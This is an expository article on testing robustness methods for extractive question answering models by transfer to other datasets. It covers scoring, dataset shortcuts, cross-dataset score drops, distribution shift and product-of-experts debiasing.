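# Testing robustness methods for question answering by transfer to other datasets

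## Reading comprehension, shortcuts and the reasoning behind the transfer test

In language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. Researchers train and test models for it on datasets of thousands of passages with questions and answers. A model can score well on a dataset by using patterns that don't hold elsewhere, and researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this. To check a method, they usually train one model with it and one without it on the same dataset, then score both on other datasets for the same task. If the model trained with the method scores higher, they take this as evidence that it depends less on such patterns. The strength of that evidence depends on the datasets and on several assumptions about them.

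### The task and its two scores

In extractive question answering, a model reads a question and a passage and answers by marking a span, an unbroken run of words in the passage. Take this invented passage:

> The Orrin Lighthouse has stood on the north coast since 1871. Clara Voss, an engineer, designed the lighthouse, and the island's fishermen paid for it. Her brother Emil kept the lamp for thirty years.

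The question is "Who designed the Orrin Lighthouse?" The reference answer, which a person has marked in the passage, is "Clara Voss".

Nearly all work on the task uses two scores from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*. Exact match (EM) is the share of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for word overlap. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose a model marks "Clara Voss, an engineer". Without the comma and the article, three words remain, and they differ from the reference, so EM is 0. Two of the three predicted words are in the reference (precision 2/3), and both reference words are in the prediction (recall 1). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

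F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

When a question has several reference answers, the scorer takes the highest F1 against any of them, then averages over all questions. Even people can score much lower on EM than on F1. Human answers on the SQuAD test set reached 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1, mostly because people disagreed about whether to include inessential words.

### Seven datasets

Much depends on who wrote the questions and whether they could see the passage. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to read Wikipedia paragraphs and write questions about them. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) also had crowdworkers write the questions for HotpotQA with Wikipedia paragraphs in view, but each question needs facts from more than one document. AdversarialQA reuses SQuAD's passages. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers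 write questions that a model tried to answer live, and kept only those it got wrong.

The people who wrote the questions for the other four datasets never saw the passages. For NewsQA, by Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), crowdworkers wrote questions from only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and other workers then looked for the answers in the full text. TriviaQA, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), pairs questions by trivia enthusiasts with web pages and Wikipedia articles that the researchers collected afterwards. SearchQA, by Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), takes its questions from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* and its passages from snippets of Google results. The last of the seven, *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, uses real Google queries, and annotators marked the answers on Wikipedia pages.

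In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) put all of these datasets except AdversarialQA into a common format, so that one model can run on all of them unchanged. They cut every passage to its first 800 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and kept only questions whose answer occurs there as a span. SQuAD is the usual training dataset, the one a model learns from. The others serve mostly as transfer datasets, used only for testing. Papers call data from the training dataset in-distribution, and data from a transfer dataset out-of-distribution or out-of-domain.

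### A shortcut, and a passage on which it fails

A program could answer the lighthouse question without working out what any sentence means. The word "who" signals that the answer is a person's name, and the passage has two. Two words separate "Clara Voss" from "designed", which is also in the question. Nine words separate "Emil" from "lighthouse", the nearest word that is also in the question (leaving out common words such as "the"). Choosing the name closer to a word from the question gives the right answer.

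Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described a rule for answering questions by choosing a span of the right type close to the question's important words. Their example from SQuAD is a question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The years are in brackets directly after the church's name, although answering seems to require reading several sentences. They built a small neural network, FastQA, around the rule. Its main component was a marker on each passage word that also occurs in the question. Adding it to a plain network raised F1 on SQuAD from 58.2 to 71.8, and the finished system scored about as well as far more complex systems of the time.

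Weissenborn and colleagues then read samples of FastQA's output. The rule covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and 35 of 55 errors came from simply applying it. The errors are better evidence that FastQA relied on the rule, since a model that understood the passage would also give correct answers that happen to lie near the question's words. But FastQA was designed with the marker, so the counts are weaker evidence about models without it.

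Suppose we add one sentence to the end of the lighthouse passage: "Henrik Dahl designed the Selby Lighthouse." The answer is still Clara Voss, and few readers would hesitate. But the rule now gives the wrong name, because no words separate "Henrik Dahl" from "designed".

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did the same to SQuAD on a large scale. Their program changed names, numbers and adjectives in a question, invented a false answer of the same type as the true one, and combined the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. When the most damaging of up to five such sentences was added to the end of each passage, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the added sentence was instead picked at random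 from these candidates, people lost only 3.4 points, but the models' losses were still large.

Large pretrained networks have since replaced those models, but the weakness has lasted. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy still depended on the distance between answer and question words in most of the SQuAD-trained models they examined, including some of the most downloaded for the task.

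A shortcut is a feature that predicts answers in a dataset but fails on some valid examples of the task. Papers also call it a spurious feature or a bias. This definition follows *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023), which counts a feature as spurious if even one valid example conflicts with it. The altered lighthouse passage is such an example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead defines shortcuts by test results, as decision rules that do well on data like the training data but fail on different data.

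The two definitions usually give the same result, but they can differ on a rule that works on both SQuAD and NewsQA and fails only on passages like the altered one. Under Mikula and colleagues' definition, the rule is a shortcut regardless of which datasets anyone has tested. Under the other definition, a researcher whose only other dataset was NewsQA would have no reason to call the rule a shortcut.

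### Why a held-out part of the same dataset cannot expose it

Researchers normally judge a model by its in-distribution score, which is its score on a part of the dataset held out from training. Rajpurkar and colleagues assigned SQuAD's articles at random, 80% to training and 10% each to development and test. Held-out questions reveal when a model has memorised its training questions, but not when it relies on a shortcut, because they come from the same kind of workers following the same instructions on the same kind of article. If the nearest-name rule works on 80% of the training questions, it works on about 80% of the held-out ones.

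Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with a toy example in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also fit new pictures made in the same way, so a high score on them doesn't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and object, the network's accuracy fell to chance. It had learned to classify by position, and more pictures of the original kind would not have changed that.

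The held-out questions can still help find shortcuts. Someone who suspects a rule can split the questions by whether the rule works on them and compare a model's accuracy on the two groups. The average score doesn't show this comparison, and the method doesn't help with rules that nobody has thought of.

### The transfer test as an argument

In the transfer test, the usual response to shortcuts, researchers train a model on one dataset, commonly SQuAD, and score it on another without further training. A robustness method is a change to training or training data that should make a model depend less on shortcuts. To judge such a method, researchers run the test with and without it and keep everything else equal. The transfer gain is the rise in score on the transfer dataset when the method is used.

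One reason to want a transfer gain has nothing to do with shortcuts. Fisch and colleagues argue that a good question answering system should cope with questions unlike its training examples, and for someone who needs a system for news articles a higher score on news articles is simply useful. The claim that the gain shows less dependence on a shortcut is stronger, and it needs four premises:

1. The shortcut works in the training dataset, so ordinary training produces a model that depends on it.
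2. The shortcut works less often in the transfer dataset, so a model that depends on it loses points there.
3. The robustness method changes nothing else that affects the score.
4. Scores on the two datasets mean the same thing.

The opening premise is well supported for the nearest-name rule and SQuAD. The FastQA results support it, and so does a count by Trischler and colleagues, who labelled 1,000 SQuAD questions by the reasoning they need and found that word matching alone was enough for 39.8%. That figure probably understates how many questions the rule can answer. The raters chose the harder label when two fitted, and a question that seems to need several sentences may still have its answer right beside its key words, as the St. Kazimierz question did.

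It is much less certain that the rule works less often on other datasets. The same raters found word matching sufficient for 32.7% of NewsQA questions, only about seven points lower than for SQuAD, even though the people who wrote the NewsQA questions had never seen the articles. AdversarialQA differs more clearly from SQuAD. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and between 2.0 and 2.2 in AdversarialQA, depending on which model the crowdworkers had to beat.

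A question written without the passage may still share many words with it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observe that SQuAD's annotators often borrowed wording from the paragraph in front of them, despite instructions to use their own words. Trivia enthusiasts had no paragraph to borrow from, but for SearchQA and the web part of TriviaQA, the researchers found the passages by typing the question into a search engine, which tends to return text containing the words of the query. The search can therefore restore the overlap that independent writing removed, and Dunn and colleagues note that their snippets may carry information about the question for this reason. On the other hand, Joshi and colleagues found that 69% of a sample of TriviaQA questions differed in sentence structure from the text that answered them, and that over three times as many as in SQuAD needed several sentences to answer.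 Neither figure measures how often the nearest name of the right type is the answer.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and are difficult for most current models. A dataset of news articles, which are written differently from Wikipedia, can meet all three conditions even if a shortcut learned on Wikipedia works equally well on it. Mikula and colleagues argue that datasets for the same task may share a bias because people collected them in similar ways. Success on a second dataset is therefore, in their view, necessary but not sufficient for a learned feature to be sound.

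The premise that the method changes only the model's reliance on the shortcut is hard to satisfy in practice. A method may give some training questions less weight or add new ones, and either can change how well the model finds span boundaries or handles unfamiliar vocabulary. If the method makes the model three points better on every kind of question, the score on the other dataset rises by three points even though the model relies on the shortcut as much as before.

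Human results alone give reason to doubt that scores mean the same thing across datasets. People reached 86.8% F1 on SQuAD, between 73.7% and 78.5% on the three AdversarialQA test sets, and 57.6% on the group of SearchQA questions whose answers could be several words long. Part of such differences comes from how researchers measure human performance. Trischler and colleagues used their own procedure and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%, while Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported 90.5% on the development set. Passage length also differs. In the common format, passages average 137 tokens in SQuAD and 784 in TriviaQA, so TriviaQA has many more wrong spans to choose from.

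Joshi and colleagues kept a document in TriviaQA if it contained the answer's words, but a human check found that about a quarter of the web questions could not be answered from their document. On those questions, a model can earn full marks by guessing a nearby name of the right type, even though a careful reader would have no grounds for an answer.

A transfer gain compares two models on the same dataset, so any difficulty that lowers both scores by the same amount cancels out. Questions that can be guessed correctly using the shortcut still distort the comparison, because they favour the model that relies on it.

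### An example with two groups of questions

Even if the method changes nothing else and the scores are fully comparable, the sign of the transfer gain depends on the test dataset. Divide the test questions into those on which the shortcut works and those on which it does not. Let *a* be the share on which it works, A1 a model's accuracy on that group and A0 its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = a × A1 + (1 − a) × A0

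Suppose a baseline model has A1 = 0.85 and A0 = 0.55, and a robustness method produces a model with A1 = 0.80 and A0 = 0.65. The second model scores 0.05 lower where the shortcut works and 0.10 higher where it fails. The difference between the groups has halved, from 0.30 to 0.15, so the second model depends less on the shortcut.

| Share of questions on which the shortcut works (a) | Baseline | Less reliant model | Difference |
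|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.790 | 0.770 | −0.020 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.7625 | −0.0125 |
| 2/3 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.725 | +0.025 |

The difference equals 0.10 − 0.15a, which is zero at a = 2/3. More generally, if a method gains G on questions where the shortcut fails and loses L on questions where the shortcut works, the two models tie at a = G / (G + L).

Suppose the shortcut works on a share a = 0.80 of the questions in the training dataset and a = 0.75 in the transfer dataset. This satisfies the premise as researchers usually put it, that the shortcut works less often in the transfer dataset. The less reliant model still scores lower there, so a researcher who trusted the test would discard a method that had successfully reduced reliance on the shortcut. For the test to work, a in the transfer dataset must be below the tie point, where the two models score equally, and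 that point depends on the method.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the two models are swapped, so that the baseline relies less on the shortcut and a change to training doubles the difference between the groups. On a transfer dataset with a = 0.80, the change brings a transfer gain of two points even though it has made the model more dependent on the shortcut. Mikula and colleagues warn that this can happen when a model scores higher on a second dataset because the two datasets share a bias.

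Researchers can't tell from a published score which case applies. They see the accuracies in the middle columns of the table, but they don't know *a*, A1 and A0 unless someone identifies the shortcut and sorts the questions by it. At *a* = 0.50, a method that added 0.025 to the baseline's accuracy in both groups would score 0.725, the same as the less reliant model, but the difference between the groups would still be 0.30. The in-distribution score would distinguish the two methods, rising to 0.815 for the uniform improvement and falling to 0.77 for the less reliant model.

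## How far models fall on a second dataset, and why

A model trained on one dataset usually scores much lower on another, whether or not it depends on a shortcut. Anyone judging a robustness method therefore needs to know how large the fall is without the method, and what besides shortcuts contributes to it. Most measurements date from 2019 and 2020, when the standard model was BERT, a network trained first on large amounts of unlabelled text, including Wikipedia and books, and then on a question answering dataset.

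### Scores without a robustness method

*Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model that does well on SQuAD has learned the task or only the dataset. It evaluates SQuAD-trained BERT on TriviaQA, QuAC, QA-SRL and QA-ZRE, leaving out questions without an answer. In QuAC, one person questions another about a Wikipedia article in a conversation. QA-SRL asks about the roles in a single sentence, such as who did what to whom, and QA-ZRE turns relations between things into questions. The last column of the table comes from another experiment in the paper, which trained one BERT model on all five datasets at once, together with two datasets for a different task.

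| Test dataset | F1, trained on SQuAD | EM, trained on SQuAD | F1, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 13.4 | 72.5 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 43.9 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 40.0 | 88.2 |

BERT trained on SQuAD scores 30 F1 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, and 31 points lower on QA-ZRE, but the two drops have different causes. Training on QuAC raised the QuAC score by less than four points, so most of that drop reflects how hard the dataset is for BERT even after training on it. Training on QA-ZRE raised the QA-ZRE score by 33 points, so the SQuAD-trained model lacked something it could have learned from that dataset. The ranking of models can also change between datasets. ELMo, a slightly older pretrained network, scored nearly five points below BERT on SQuAD but nearly five points above it on QA-ZRE.

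A better yardstick than the SQuAD score is therefore the score of the same kind of model trained on the transfer dataset itself. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, made this comparison for ten datasets. They took exactly 75,000 training examples from each large dataset, so that size could not explain the differences. For the average dataset, the best model trained elsewhere scored 31.5% lower than a model trained on the dataset itself. That figure is lenient, because it uses the most suitable training dataset for each target. These are some of the individual EM scores for BERT:

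| Training dataset | Test dataset | EM | EM when trained on the test dataset | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | NewsQA | 31.8 | 46.0 | 69% |
| NewsQA | SQuAD | 60.4 | 78.0 | 77% |
| SQuAD | HotpotQA | 11.8 | 24.2 | 49% |
| HotpotQA | SQuAD | 54.5 | 78.0 | 70% |
| SQuAD | SearchQA | 8.4 | 52.2 | 16% |
| SearchQA | SQuAD | 23.3 | 78.0 | 30% |
| SearchQA | TriviaQA, with Google snippets | 53.2 | 60.7 | 88% |

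Across the other large datasets, counting two versions of TriviaQA, the SQuAD-trained model retained on average 53% of the score of a model trained on the transfer dataset itself. This share has its own weakness, because it also depends on how much training data the transfer dataset has. On a small set of Google queries with 1,300 training examples, a model trained on TriviaQA reached 35.4 EM, while a model trained on the set itself reached 30.8, so the share retained was 115%.

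Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on each of five datasets and tested every model on all five. They used SQuAD 2.0, a later version of SQuAD that adds questions the passage doesn't answer, and kept such questions in the other datasets too. A model gets full marks on these questions by declining to answer. The table gives F1 scores. The last row comes from a separate test, in which they deleted every word of each question and scored each model on the dataset it was trained on.

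| Training dataset | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |
| Test dataset, no question | 49.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.4 |

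Some of these transfer scores are close to what a model can get without reading the question. On SQuAD, the four models trained on other datasets scored between 39.4 and 53.5, while the SQuAD-trained model scored 49.5 when given no question, largely by declining to answer. On QuAC, the models trained on other datasets all scored within 1.5 points of the no-question score. A small rise in either column could just mean that a model declines to answer more often.

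To examine what made a question easy, Sen and Saffari also computed the share of each question's words that occur anywhere in the passage and counted how many of the five models answered it correctly. More models answered correctly when the overlap was higher. But when the passage held no answer, fewer models correctly identified the question as unanswerable if the overlap was high.

On its own, the result for answerable questions would be weak evidence of a shortcut, because questions that use the passage's own words are easier for careful readers too. The errors on unanswerable questions are harder to explain without a shortcut. Four of the five models in each count had trained on a different dataset, so models seem to use the shortcut on unfamiliar data as well. But the measure doesn't account for where the shared words are in the passage, so it doesn't show whether the models chose the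 nearest name.

### Question style and source text

NewsQA uses the same CNN articles as an older dataset, usually called CNN, which has fill-in-the-blank questions. A program made these by deleting a name from one of the summary points that accompany each article. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Reading Comprehension*, used the two datasets to compare the influence of the text with that of the questions. BERT trained on CNN reached only 9.4 EM on NewsQA, or 18% of the score of a model trained on NewsQA. BERT trained on SQuAD, which has different articles but ordinary questions, reached 40.0, or 77%. A model trained on CNN lost no performance on the *Daily Mail* dataset, which has the same kind of fill-in-the-blank questions about another outlet's news.

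The datasets differ in their kinds of answers as well as their kinds of questions, which slightly confounds the comparison. Every CNN answer is a name, but in Trischler and colleagues' count, persons, places and other named entities make up only 28.4% of NewsQA's answers. Clauses and common noun phrases are both more frequent than persons. A model trained only to mark names will miss many of the other answers even if it interprets the question correctly.

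A more extreme case is WikiHop, where a question is an entity and the name of a relation, not a sentence. No model that Talmor and Berant trained on another dataset scored above 12.6 EM on it. After further training on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples, EM rose to 50.5, and they concluded that the form of the questions had been the obstacle. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading (2020)* describes the same poor transfer with WikiHop, and also with SearchQA, whose passages are not made of coherent sentences. Neither failure is evidence of a shortcut, since a model may fail on such input only because it was not trained on any.

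TriviaQA pairs the same questions with Wikipedia pages and with snippets from Google and Bing, so researchers can vary the passages and keep the questions fixed. On Google snippets, Talmor and Berant's model scored 60.7 EM after training on Google snippets and 48.4 after training on Wikipedia pages. On Wikipedia pages, it scored 50.1 after training on Wikipedia and 43.3 after training on Google snippets. Switching between the two search engines lowered the score by at most 3.5 points.

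These losses could come partly from a shortcut, but not from question style. A search engine picks snippets for their similarity to the question, so a model trained on them may learn to rely on words shared by the question and the text more than a model trained on whole pages does. Snippets are also fragments written in a different style from encyclopedia articles, and the experiment measures the effects of both differences together.

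Transfer also depends on the text a network was trained on before question answering. Talmor and Berant ran the same tests with DocQA, a network without BERT's pretraining. Replacing it with BERT raised EM from 23.4 to 31.8 for transfer from SQuAD to NewsQA, but lowered it from 9.5 to 8.4 for SQuAD to SearchQA. In general, BERT helped most on Wikipedia and news text and much less on web snippets. *To Adapt or to Annotate (2022)* found a similar problem in systems that must find the passage as well as the answer. Models trained on Wikipedia did especially badly on text from the programming site Stack Overflow and the medical database PubMed, even though the questions required similar reading skills.

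### Reasoning and the length of answers

Like SQuAD, DROP consists of crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia passages, but many of its questions require comparing or selecting among several facts. Cao and colleagues kept only the questions whose answer is a span. Even on these, their SQuAD-trained model reached only 19.1 EM, compared with 44.7 for a model trained on DROP. The DROP-trained model reached 70% of the attainable score on SQuAD.

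Models trained on SQuAD get little practice in connecting sentences. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of each passage, their SQuAD model retained 93% of its F1, whereas their TriviaQA model, tested on TriviaQA, retained 66%. A model that can't compare two numbers will fail on DROP whether or not it uses shortcuts, and removing shortcuts would not teach it to compare them.

Datasets also have different conventions for how much text to mark as the answer. The gap between EM and F1 roughly measures this effect, because only F1 gives partial credit. In Yogatama and colleagues' results, partial credit accounts for 8 of BERT's 86.5 F1 points on SQuAD and 22 of its 35.6 points on TriviaQA. Some of the answers that earned partial credit were probably in the right place with the wrong boundaries, although a wrong name that shares a word with the right one also earns it.

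Hazen, Dhuliawala and Boies (2019), in *Towards Domain Adaptation from Limited Data for Question Answering*, tested the effect of answer length. They trained BERT on a combination of SQuAD, NewsQA and MS MARCO (questions from the search engine Bing), then tested it on questions about a BMW manual. The model reached an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on car manuals. More than half of the answers in the manuals are over 20 words long, while 85% of SQuAD answers have five words or fewer.

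To correct for this, Hazen and colleagues retrained the general model and gave each training example a weight that depended only on the length of its answer:

weight = (share of answers of that length in the manual) / (share of answers of that length in the training data)

The model trained on the same questions as before, none of them about cars, but long answers now counted for more, with the weight capped at 10. F1 rose to 0.70, which closed about 30% of the gap.

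Reweighting the training data by a property unrelated to shortcuts improved transfer by six points. A robustness method that reweights examples could produce a similar gain by accident if the examples it favours have answers more like those in the transfer dataset. Such a gain would not be evidence that the model had stopped using a shortcut.

Hazen and colleagues also found that further training on only 190 questions about the manual raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.77, closing about 60% of the gap. So few examples can hardly have taught the model much about reading. It more likely learned what kind of span counts as an answer in the new dataset, though it could also have picked up patterns that work only there.

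### Converting datasets to a common format

Results for the same pair of datasets can differ widely between papers. BERT-base trained on SQuAD scored 57.4 F1 on NewsQA in Cao and colleagues' experiments, 50.2 in Hazen and colleagues', and 41.1 in Sen and Saffari's. For models trained on SQuAD and tested on QuAC, Yogatama and colleagues reported 56.2 and Sen and Saffari reported 20.2. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team prepared the data. Cao and colleagues dropped unanswerable questions, as did Yogatama and colleagues, while Sen and Saffari kept them.

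How a dataset is prepared also changes how hard it is for a model trained on it. In Natural Questions, a system normally has to find the relevant part of a Wikipedia page and then the short answer inside it. Sen and Saffari gave their model the relevant part, on average 96 words long, and asked only for the short answer. It scored 73.5 F1, against a published 52.7 for BERT on the original task. Two other datasets became harder. On QuAC, F1 fell from a published 54.4 to 33.3 because they removed the earlier turns of each conversation, without which a question such as "What did she do next?" has no clear meaning. On NewsQA, F1 fell from 66.8 to 60.1 because they put unanswerable questions back.

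This can change how well a shortcut works without changing what a model has learned. Sen and Saffari tried a rule that uses only the first word of the question and returns the first person for "who", the first date for "when", and so on. It scored 35.9 F1 on their shortened Natural Questions and 11.3 on NewsQA, where passages average 709 words. They didn't test it on full Wikipedia pages, but a page contains many more names and dates than a paragraph, so the first one would presumably be right less often.

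Conversion can even introduce a shortcut into the training labels. The CNN dataset gives the name that answers each question but doesn't specify which mention to mark. When a name occurred several times, Cao and colleagues marked the mention closest to the other names in the question. This is a sensible guess, but it makes nearness to the question's words a better predictor of the marked span than it would otherwise be. Talmor and Berant marked the first mention instead, so their labels favour early positions in the text.

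Labels on the transfer dataset can be wrong in ways that no model could correct. *To Adapt or to Annotate* examined 50 wrong predictions for each of its target datasets, all from cases where a retrieved passage contained the words of the reference answer. In about 65% of these cases, the passage didn't answer the question. For example, one question asked for the name of the president's office in the White House, and the reference answer was "oval". The passage described a tunnel connecting the Oval Office to another part of the building.

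### Changing only the source text

Any two datasets differ in many ways, so a low transfer score has no single explanation. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tried to remove all but one of these differences by repeating SQuAD's collection procedure on new text. They made four test sets of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. One used Wikipedia articles from the same list as SQuAD, excluding those in SQuAD's training or development sets. The other three used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

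They hired crowdworkers with the same qualifications as SQuAD's, gave them the same instructions, interface and time, and paid them the same rate, adjusted for inflation. They also matched the lengths of the passages. The process differed slightly because the platform that had managed the original workers no longer existed, and because each worker wrote questions on at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

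Miller and colleagues split the difference between an old and a new score into three parts. Let S be the original test set and D the wider population of questions that it samples, with S′ and D′ the same for a new test set. L is a model's average loss, so a higher L means a worse score. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The terms on the right cancel so that only the two on the left remain. Each bracket describes a different reason for the scores to differ:

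- L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had compared models on the same SQuAD test set for years, so the best models might suit those particular questions better than SQuAD-like questions in general.
- L(D) − L(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of changing the kind of question or text.
- L(D′) − L(S′) is the generalisation gap, the random error from testing on a finite sample.

Random error was small, with an average confidence interval of ±0.6 F1 on the new Wikipedia set. Because that set's text is similar in kind to SQuAD's, it can also be used to estimate the adaptivity gap. Over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard scored on average only 1.5 F1 points lower on it. The new scores also rose almost linearly with the old ones and did not level off among the best models, as they would have if years of tuning to one test set had inflated the old scores. For the other three sets,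 most of the difference must therefore come from the distribution gap.

Models lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. They also lost 1.5 points on new Wikipedia text, so the change of source accounts for roughly 2, 12.5 and 16 points of those drops. Different text can therefore lower scores substantially even when everything else about a dataset stays nearly the same. News articles, the usual example of a transfer dataset for SQuAD, caused the smallest drop of the three.

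Even here, the questions can change along with the text, because people ask different questions about a blender than about a cathedral. To check this, Miller and colleagues sorted questions into categories and averaged each model's per-category F1 on SQuAD, weighted by the category shares of the new set. This gives the expected score if only the mix of questions had changed. On Reddit, the mix of answer types predicted a loss of two to three points, and differences in sentence structure between question and answer predicted 1.9, but the actual loss was 14.0. The type of reasoning predicted almost nothing. The *New York Times* and Amazon sets had very different drops, although 16.7% of the questions in each needed several sentences to answer.

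Miller and colleagues didn't measure shortcuts. Their workers, like SQuAD's, could see the passage and presumably borrowed its wording to a similar extent. The difference in sentence structure between questions and answers was also about the same in all the sets. A rule based on word overlap may therefore work nearly as well on Amazon reviews as on Wikipedia. If so, the rule explains little of the 17-point drop, and a method that reduced the drop might do so by handling informal language better. But the rule may also fail more often on reviews, because their sentences are looser. To find out, someone would have to sort the questions by whether the rule works on them.

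A single score can be misleading. XLNet, the best model on SQuAD at the time, lost nearly 10 F1 points but 40 exact-match (EM) points on the *New York Times* set, so it must often have marked a span that overlapped the right answer without matching it. Other versions of XLNet did not have this problem, and correcting for unusual characters in the text did not remove it.

### What human scores rule out

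If people also do worse on a second dataset, its questions may be harder or its reference answers less reliable. Human scores are therefore a natural control, but those published for most transfer datasets are difficult to use. On NewsQA, people scored 46.5 EM, and Talmor and Berant's NewsQA-trained BERT scored almost the same, 46.0. For SearchQA, Dunn and colleagues gave thirteen master's students up to 40 minutes to answer as many questions as they could. The students correctly answered 67.0% of the questions with one-word answers, which was less than expected, and Dunn and colleagues suspected that noisy snippets and fatigue had lowered the score. These scores don't measure how well a careful and practised person could do.

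Miller and colleagues designed their human test to compare scores across datasets. The graduate students and postdocs on the team first practised on 500 SQuAD training questions and compared their answers with the references to learn how much text to mark. They then answered about 1,000 questions from SQuAD and about 1,000 from each new set. Their F1 on SQuAD was 95.1, far above the 86.8 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had measured with crowdworkers. Their F1 fell by 0.1 points on the *New York Times*, 2.9 on Reddit and 3.0 on Amazon.

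The table compares them with three models. BERT-Large is the bigger version of BERT, and BiDAF is a network from 2016.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

People lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set and only another 0.3 going from there to Amazon reviews, so little of their loss on Amazon came from the text being reviews. Between the same two sets, BERT-Large fell 10.0 points and XLNet fell 10.6, although XLNet had matched the human score on both Wikipedia sets.

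This rules out the explanation that the Amazon questions are too ambiguous, or their reference answers too poor, for anyone to score well. A rise in the Bayes error, the lowest error any predictor could achieve, therefore can't account for the whole drop. Miller and colleagues also found that removing faulty questions and answers by hand from part of the Amazon set changed the models' average F1 by only 0.09 points.

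The human scores don't show that the models lost points through shortcuts. A reader who uses no shortcuts but knows little about kitchen products or how people write online could show the same pattern as the models. The people tested had presumably read product reviews and online discussions for years, while BERT had learned mostly from edited text. They could also draw on everyday knowledge, which was needed to match the question to its answer in 8.3% of a SQuAD sample, 20.3% of a Reddit sample and 18.8% of an Amazon sample. People also scored close to the maximum on every set, so they could have found the Amazon questions somewhat harder without losing many points.

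## Training methods that give less weight to examples a shortcut can solve

Hazen and colleagues improved transfer by weighting training questions only by the length of their answers. The best-known robustness methods also change how much a model learns from each example, but they base the change on whether a shortcut solves the example. Researchers build a bias model, a deliberately limited model that can solve examples only through a shortcut, and run it on the training dataset to see which examples it solves. Then they train the main model to learn less from those examples and discard the bias model before testing.

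The idea is that training on a question does not push a model to learn anything beyond the nearest-name rule if the rule already answers it. Questions on which the rule fails do push it to learn more, but a dataset like SQuAD may contain too few of them to have much effect in ordinary training.

### Building a bias model

A bias model can be any predictor that does well on the training dataset but that researchers expect to do badly on other datasets. For SQuAD, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. This bias model compares the question with each sentence of the passage and gives every word in a sentence the same score, so it can pick a sentence but not an answer within it. For TriviaQA, the bias model's only input is which words a separate program has tagged as names of people, places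 or organisations.

Both designs require someone to know the shortcut in advance. Mixed Capacity Ensembles, the method in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), avoids this by training a small network together with a large one. The small network should pick up the simple patterns and leave the large one to learn the rest, as Clark (2020) explains in *Training Models to Ignore Dataset Bias*. The method assumes instead that shortcuts are simpler than the skills researchers want models to learn.

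### Product of experts

An extractive model outputs two sets of probabilities over the words of the passage, one for where the answer starts and one for where it ends. The methods treat each set separately and in the same way. Let p_i be the main model's probability for word i, and b_i the bias model's. In a product of experts, training multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

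p̂_i = p_i × b_i / Σ_j (p_j × b_j)

Papers usually write this as p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The training loss is −log p̂_c, where c is the correct word. Training changes only the main model's parameters, and only the main model is used at test time.

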